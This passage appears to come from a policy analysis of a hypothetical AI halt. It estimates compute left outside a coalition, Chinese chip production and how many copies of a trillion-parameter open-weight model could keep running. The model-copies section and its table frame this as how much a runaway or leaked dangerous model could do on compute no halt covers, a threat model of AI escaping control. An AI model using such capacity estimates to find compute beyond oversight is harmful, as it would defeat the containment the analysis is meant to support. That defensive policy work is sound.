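The 6.7 million H100e that the allied coalition leaves running belong to hundreds of owners in many countries, and many are in clusters too small to matter. Together they could in theory finish a frontier run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about two days, but that estimate would be misleading because it treats them as a single cluster. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese companies would have to concentrate their chips more than any American laboratory does, although they compete fiercely.

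In ChinaTalk's November model, Chinese firms rent 1.2 million H100e abroad, a third of their frontier-usable compute, which implies a total of about 3.6 million. But the model counts clusters as small as 2,000 chips, and a cluster of that size would need 20 years for a frontier run. ServerNews reports, alongside IFP's estimates, that the US has about 16 times as much compute for training as China. The US has only about seven times as much compute in total. If both ratios are right, a halt that covered only training would lose less than half as much from China's absence as the location shares suggest.

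For a halt on frontier training, the most important figure is the number of sites it doesn't cover that hold 50,000 H100e or more. There may be a few dozen, including Horinger, Nusajaya and Z.ai's reported gigawatt site.

### How many copies of a model could keep running

Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, has a trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 500 GB, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so an ordinary server with eight of them can hold one copy of the model, with 140 GB left for conversations in progress.

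Each copy can serve many users at once. Epoch AI estimated that the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could run this model at between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second, and calibrated the estimate against 111 benchmark runs. The low end applies when each request contains 128,000 tokens of text, which is typical of an agent on a long programming task, and the high end applies to short requests of 8,000 tokens.

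Those chips amount to roughly 8.5 million H100e. They could run 14 million agents on long tasks or about 570 million short conversations, each at 35 tokens per second, the minimum speed Epoch AI assumed users would accept. The figures below are scaled in proportion from these.

| Stock left running | H100e | Separate eight-chip servers | Agents on long tasks | Short conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
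| Russia | 20,000 | 2,500 | 34,000 | 1.3 million |
| 1% of the world's stock | 400,000 | 50,000 | 670,000 | 27 million |
| After a halt that includes China | 2.3 million | 290,000 | 3.9 million | 150 million |
| After a halt without China | 6.7 million | 840,000 | 11 million | 450 million |

The last two columns are upper limits. They assume that every chip works as efficiently per unit of arithmetic as Nvidia's Blackwells and that the operator has given up all other work. Someone who wanted a dangerous model to think as fast as possible would also have far fewer copies of it. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the output per chip from 5,900 tokens per second to 200, so each chip could serve only about 1/300 as many users.

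A leaked frontier model would probably be larger than Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI guesses is significantly smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A model five times the size of Kimi K2.6 would need four or five servers per copy.

The server column, however, is too low for China because it is calculated from H100e. That method counts China's H20s as 28,000 servers, but they would fill almost 190,000. Each of those servers could hold the whole model, since an H20 has more memory than an H100.

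Even after large deductions, no plausible coalition would bring the number of possible copies close to zero. Stopping most of the world's compute would still limit how much a runaway model could do at once and allow time to find the remaining compute, which may be the most a halt on inference can achieve in its first days.

### How the uncovered stock grows during a halt

Companies in the United States, the allied countries and China make practically all AI chips. If China stays out of the coalition, Huawei and its smaller competitors keep producing chips, and the amount of compute still running after a year or more depends mainly on whether the coalition also stops selling chips to countries outside it.

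| Uncovered compute (million H100e) | At the start | After a week | After a year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without China, chip exports stop | 6.7 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 11 |
| Without China, chip exports continue | 6.7 | 6.8 | 13 | 27 |
| With China, chip exports stop | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The top row assumes that all Chinese makers, using only Chinese memory, produce 1 million H100e in the first year, 1.5 million in the second and 2.2 million in the third. This is more than Epoch AI's scenario for Huawei without foreign memory, because it also includes Huawei's competitors and Huawei's chips with slower memory. If Chinese memory makers met their most ambitious targets, the three-year figure would be much higher. Smuggling at the 2025 rate would add about half a million H100e a year if Nvidia's factories were still running.

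The second row's first-year figure follows IFP's forecast that China's compute, including what it rents, will grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100e by the end of 2027. About 65% of that would come from US-designed chips, according to ServerNews, so most of it depends on companies the coalition could control. The three-year figure is based on fourfold growth, in line with Europe 2031's forecast that global growth will slow from about 2.2-fold a year today to 1.25-fold by 2031.

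Over one week, new production adds little compute compared with chips that buyers have received but not yet switched on. Epoch AI roughly estimates that about a fifth of the compute sold by the end of 2025 was not yet running. If the same is true of the uncovered 6.7 million H100e, about 1.3 million H100e would come online over the following three months, or 100,000 a week. In that case, somewhat less than 6.7 million H100e would be running when the halt began.

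If China joins the halt, the compute outside it has no large source of new chips, and would probably shrink as machines fail and inspectors find some of those still running. If China does not join, that compute would grow by more than half in three years, even under a perfect export ban. China's cooperation therefore matters more in a long halt than its current stock of chips suggests.

Better algorithms could matter more than all of this. If the compute needed for a given level of ability kept falling threefold a year, a run that now takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 2 × 10^25 after three years. Horinger could do that in a week instead of six months, without new chips. Algorithmic progress would probably slow if the leading American laboratories stopped working, since they have the most compute for experiments. But even much slower progress could add more effective compute than Huawei's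 chip production.
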